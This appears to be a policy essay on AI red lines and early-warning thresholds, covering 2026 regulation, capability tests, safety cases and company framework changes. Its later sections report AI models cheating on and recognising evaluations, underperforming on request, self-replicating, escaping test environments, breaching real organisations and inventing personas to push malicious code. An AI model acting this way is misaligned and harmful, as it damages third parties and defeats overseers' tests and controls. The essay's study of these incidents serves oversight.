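In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become instruments of industrial policy that protect chosen companies and control access to markets. In Dong's account, mostly American institutions write the standards by which American companies' models are judged safe. Dong still wants rigorous tests before release, but would have scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide together what to test and what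 evidence to demand. The Venice scientists could accept most of this, but Dong's criticism suggests that Chinese officials would distrust market penalties unless China had helped to set the thresholds.

### Laws and agreements in late 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI perhaps comes closest to the Venice procedure. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk by capability and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on why a new model's risks are acceptable, and normally bring in independent evaluators. But they choose the tiers themselves and don't need the AI Office's approval before release. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient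 to deal with rogue AI systems.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek fines, but no official has to approve a model before its release.

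Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, Reuters noted. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The audits resemble those in the Venice plan, but their value will depend on how much the auditors are allowed to see.

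Chinese leaders have put more emphasis on emergencies. The national emergency response plan of February 2025 covers AI safety, and in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. These are general instructions to officials and don't set capability levels for particular models.

China and the United States have also discussed a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two presidents met in Washington later that week but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before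 the first AI crisis*).

On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries planned to set up the channel and would also discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

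Experts disagree about how much such a channel would help. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that it could work without mutual trust because both countries share the same vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that they would use it effectively. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which is a discouraging precedent. The channel would provide the incident reporting in the Venice plan, but it would give early warning only if the two governments also agreed to report dangerous test results.

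### The October letter and LeCun's objection

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter after several models had broken out of their test environments. They asked for an international body to set standards for containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment. Developers would report every containment failure, and the body would eventually publish the reports, according to Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" that would also regulate testing and release.

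The signatories considered voluntary commitments inadequate. They wanted developers to keep advanced models off external networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They aimed the strictest rules at "cyber-capable" models, so someone would again have to decide how capable a model must be for those rules to apply.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable". In his view, the AI agents did what people had asked, and the companies had designed their test environments badly. In Seoul the day before the letter appeared, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers. 박 (2026) reports in *얀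 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he also expected AI to improve gradually, with no sudden leap to a system that could dominate humanity.

LeCun may well be right about the test environments, and the letter's signatories want better ones too. His other arguments weaken the Venice plan less. Jailbreaks can get around the training he mentions, which is why Anthropic added separate filters. Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, and the Venice scientists wanted a similar requirement for AI. If AI does improve gradually, authorities will have more time to act after a model passes an early-warning threshold.

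## Whether the thresholds would give warning in time

The early-warning thresholds would do their job only if four premises hold:

1. Tests detect a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.
2. The lead time, meaning the interval between a model's passing the threshold and its successors' reaching the red line, is long enough to prepare safeguards.
3. Developers can make a high-confidence safety case for a model above the threshold.
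4. Developers and states act on the threshold once a model reaches it.

If any of these premises fails, the warning comes too late or changes nothing. The evidence is strongest for the first and weakest for the third.

### Tests that understate ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and international warnings followed. AISI tested Mythos Preview and saw this ability before Anthropic deployed the model.

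How much ability a test reveals depends on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. It usually limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours under that limit and 14 hours with 50 million tokens. A simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Long tasks need the most tokens, so a tight limit first hides the abilities nearest to a red line.

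AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. But a regulator who treated the capped score as a measure of the model's full capability would badly underestimate the model.

A single test before release can also miss later gains. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated attack that no model had solved before. Anthropic had not released a new model in between.

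Models may also behave differently when tested. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but found no evidence that any had tried it spontaneously. In July 2026, a post on AISI's *Blog* reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That November, researchers writing in *Notes*, published by the non-profit evaluator METR, compared 19 tests of alignment, meaning how a model behaves, with 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This does not prove that the models exploit what they notice, but it is a serious problem for the red lines on power seeking and deception, where evaluators have to measure behaviour as well as ability.

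A defender of the thresholds can reply that testers don't need an exact score, because the authorities can set the threshold low and treat a model as having crossed it whenever they cannot rule that out, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

That reply answers most of the objection, but once models reach the top of a test, nobody can use it to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Every new frontier model then counts as past the threshold, and everything depends on the safety case. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

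### The lead time

How far below the red line a threshold must lie depends on how fast models improve. In the earlier formula, the growth g is the monthly gain r multiplied by the number of months m that safeguards take:

T ≤ R − e − (r × m)

Suppose scores rise by 3 points a month, safeguards take 5 months to put in place and the test may err by 5 points. The threshold must be at least 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 points below the red line. If the red line is at 80, the threshold can be no higher than 60. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the gap grows to 35 points and the threshold must drop to 45. A state that left it at 60 would have only two and a half months, after allowing for error, to put the safeguards in place.

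Besides engineering, the five months have to cover the wait until the next test, the test itself (at least one to two weeks for METR's), the writing of the safety case, and the experts' review.

Progress on these tests looks exponential, so a doubling time describes it better than points per month. If the time horizon doubles every d months and safeguards take m months, the threshold must be no higher than the red line's task length divided by 2^(m/d). The table assumes that safeguards take eight months and that the test has no error. The figures from METR (2026) are for 50% reliability, and the last row, which AISI calculated from METR's data, is for 80%.

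| Estimate | Doubling time | Highest threshold, as a share of the red line's task length |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 50% |
| METR, software tasks, whole period | 6.5 months | 42% |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 31% |
| METR, software tasks, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 28% |
| AISI, from METR's software data since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 27% |

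A government that had set its threshold in November 2025 at half the red line, expecting eight months of warning, would have learned three months later that the warning period was less than five months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI does not know whether these two models mark the start of a new trend, and its estimates for long tasks depend on only six tasks. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models.

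Test error makes this much worse. The 2-hour and 14-hour figures in AISI's results differ by a factor of seven, or about 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that is 13 months of progress, more than the lead time in the example. AISI also found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget.

The strongest argument for the second premise is that progress has been regular enough to project. AISI's estimate from before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The authorities could therefore lower a threshold as the pace rises, but they would have to do it faster than most regulators make changes.

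The thresholds could also slow development, since a developer waiting for experts' approval makes no progress on that model, but its competitors would carry on. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Even if every developer of closed models stopped at the threshold, software makers might have only about half a year before anyone could download a model of similar ability.

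These rates are for cyber and software work, and progress towards the weapons red line may be faster or slower. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the scientists who met in London in April 2026 treated events in cyber as a warning for biology and loss of control.

### Safety cases without the science

The Venice signatories conceded much of the objection to the third premise, writing in IDAIS's text that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control and safeguard very advanced AI. They also asked developers for a quantitative safety case, on the grounds that this is common practice in other safety-critical engineering.

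Estimating the probability of an accident from the smaller failures that lead to it is common practice, and has worked for accidents that engineers had hardly ever seen. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson and colleagues base their approach on this study but explain that the method transfers badly to AI, because it assumes that engineers can list the ways a system may fail. A language model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody listed.

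Failures may also be connected. Suppose that a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of dangerous requests. Both will miss one request in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one in 100 if the same trick defeats both. A risk model with ten such quantities has 45 pairs that might be connected, and most current models treat them as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. They found no consensus on the best methods. They also point out that safety cases are not meant to produce numerical estimates of risk, so a separate risk model would have to supply them.

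*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three arguments that a safety case can use. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it is largely unavailable once a model crosses an early-warning threshold, so the developer then needs one of the others. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the expert effort this took differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Evidence that a model is unlikely to attempt harm comes partly from alignment tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests.

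If nobody can make the case, experts withhold approval and the model stays in the laboratory, so in principle the plan fails safely. But the threshold then becomes a ban of unknown length, which gives the developer a strong reason to get the threshold changed or to offer a weaker argument.

### Company policies under pressure

In 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its safety conditions, as Stelling and colleagues note. They credit the company with explaining the change, made in version 3 of its responsible scaling policy, publicly and at length. The earlier version they scored already said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if other developers lacked equivalent safeguards, reasoning that the extra risk from its own models would then be small.

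Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework similarly lets the company weigh how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment. It also makes some thresholds vaguer. Previously, a model reached one level for AI research if it substantially sped up progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and omits the example. xAI's policy of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but xAI had removed that commitment by August.

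The companies' argument about competition has some merit. A careful developer that stops alone may fall behind a careless one, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could have this effect. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest an excuse to lower theirs.

It is harder to establish whether companies loosened their rules because a model was about to reach a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI, but that does not show why the companies made them. Some changes may reflect better knowledge. In August 2026, Anthropic began blocking fewer biology requests, but this changed a safeguard rather than a threshold.

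The policies were weak even before some of these revisions. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would get 54%. Ten of the 12 earned at least half marks for their rules on who decides whether a model goes ahead. But most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing pauses, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

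These scores warrant some caution because the researchers worked at SaferAI and measured companies against a framework that SaferAI staff had helped write. They also judged companies only by their documents, so a company that does more than it promises gets no credit for it.

Law could make the promises harder to break. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation, and the company can rewrite the framework. State control, as in the Venice plan, would remove that freedom. But states also compete, and a government that fears falling behind may treat its thresholds much as the companies treated theirs.

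### Has a model crossed the replication line?

All four premises depend on people being able to agree on where a red line is. In December 2024, three months after the Venice meeting, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai declared that AI had already crossed the red line on self-replication. They gave two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, software tools and an instruction to copy themselves. One model produced a separate running copy in half of its trials, and the other did so in nine out of ten.

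Seven months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory found no model that crossed its own red line for self-replication. The Fudan team had required only a working copy on the researchers' equipment. Shanghai AI Laboratory looked for unsupervised copying to other machines, and it based its red lines on scenarios in which the copying leads to harm.

Read literally, IDAIS's Beijing wording supports the Fudan researchers' position, because they had approved the copies but the models made them without assistance. One could object that the tools and the computer were a form of assistance, and the Beijing signatories did not define the word.

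If the Fudan replication result counts, two models that anyone could download had crossed a line that no system should cross, with no visible consequences. That line makes more sense as an early warning. In AISI's simplified replication tests, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

### Break-ins during cyber tests

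In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests*, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth case, dating from January, in transcripts the first search had missed.

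In the most serious of the first three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and continued after recognising that the system was real, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded it within an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

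AISI also had an incident that month, in which models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that this was not an escape, because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

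The Beijing red line on cyberattacks has two conditions, autonomy and serious harm. The attacks were autonomous in the ordinary sense, because the models were told to solve hacking exercises and nobody told them to attack real organisations. But AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and a few hundred rows of data and 15 downloads do not obviously amount to a serious loss, though the scientists gave no figure for one.

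But the red line forbids the ability to carry out such an attack, and an attack that fails because one person was alert is weak evidence of what the model could do elsewhere. AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. Mythos Preview had already completed AISI's simulated company attack in 6 of 10 attempts, although that network had no active defences and the model started with access to it. The evidence shows that some models are at least near the line, which is enough to pass an early-warning threshold, but it does not show that a model could cause serious losses against well-defended targets.

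The incidents are also relevant to the first premise. The models used their abilities against real targets during tests meant to measure those abilities, so a test has to be secure before it can serve as a warning. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in, and cyber time horizons were doubling in less time than that.
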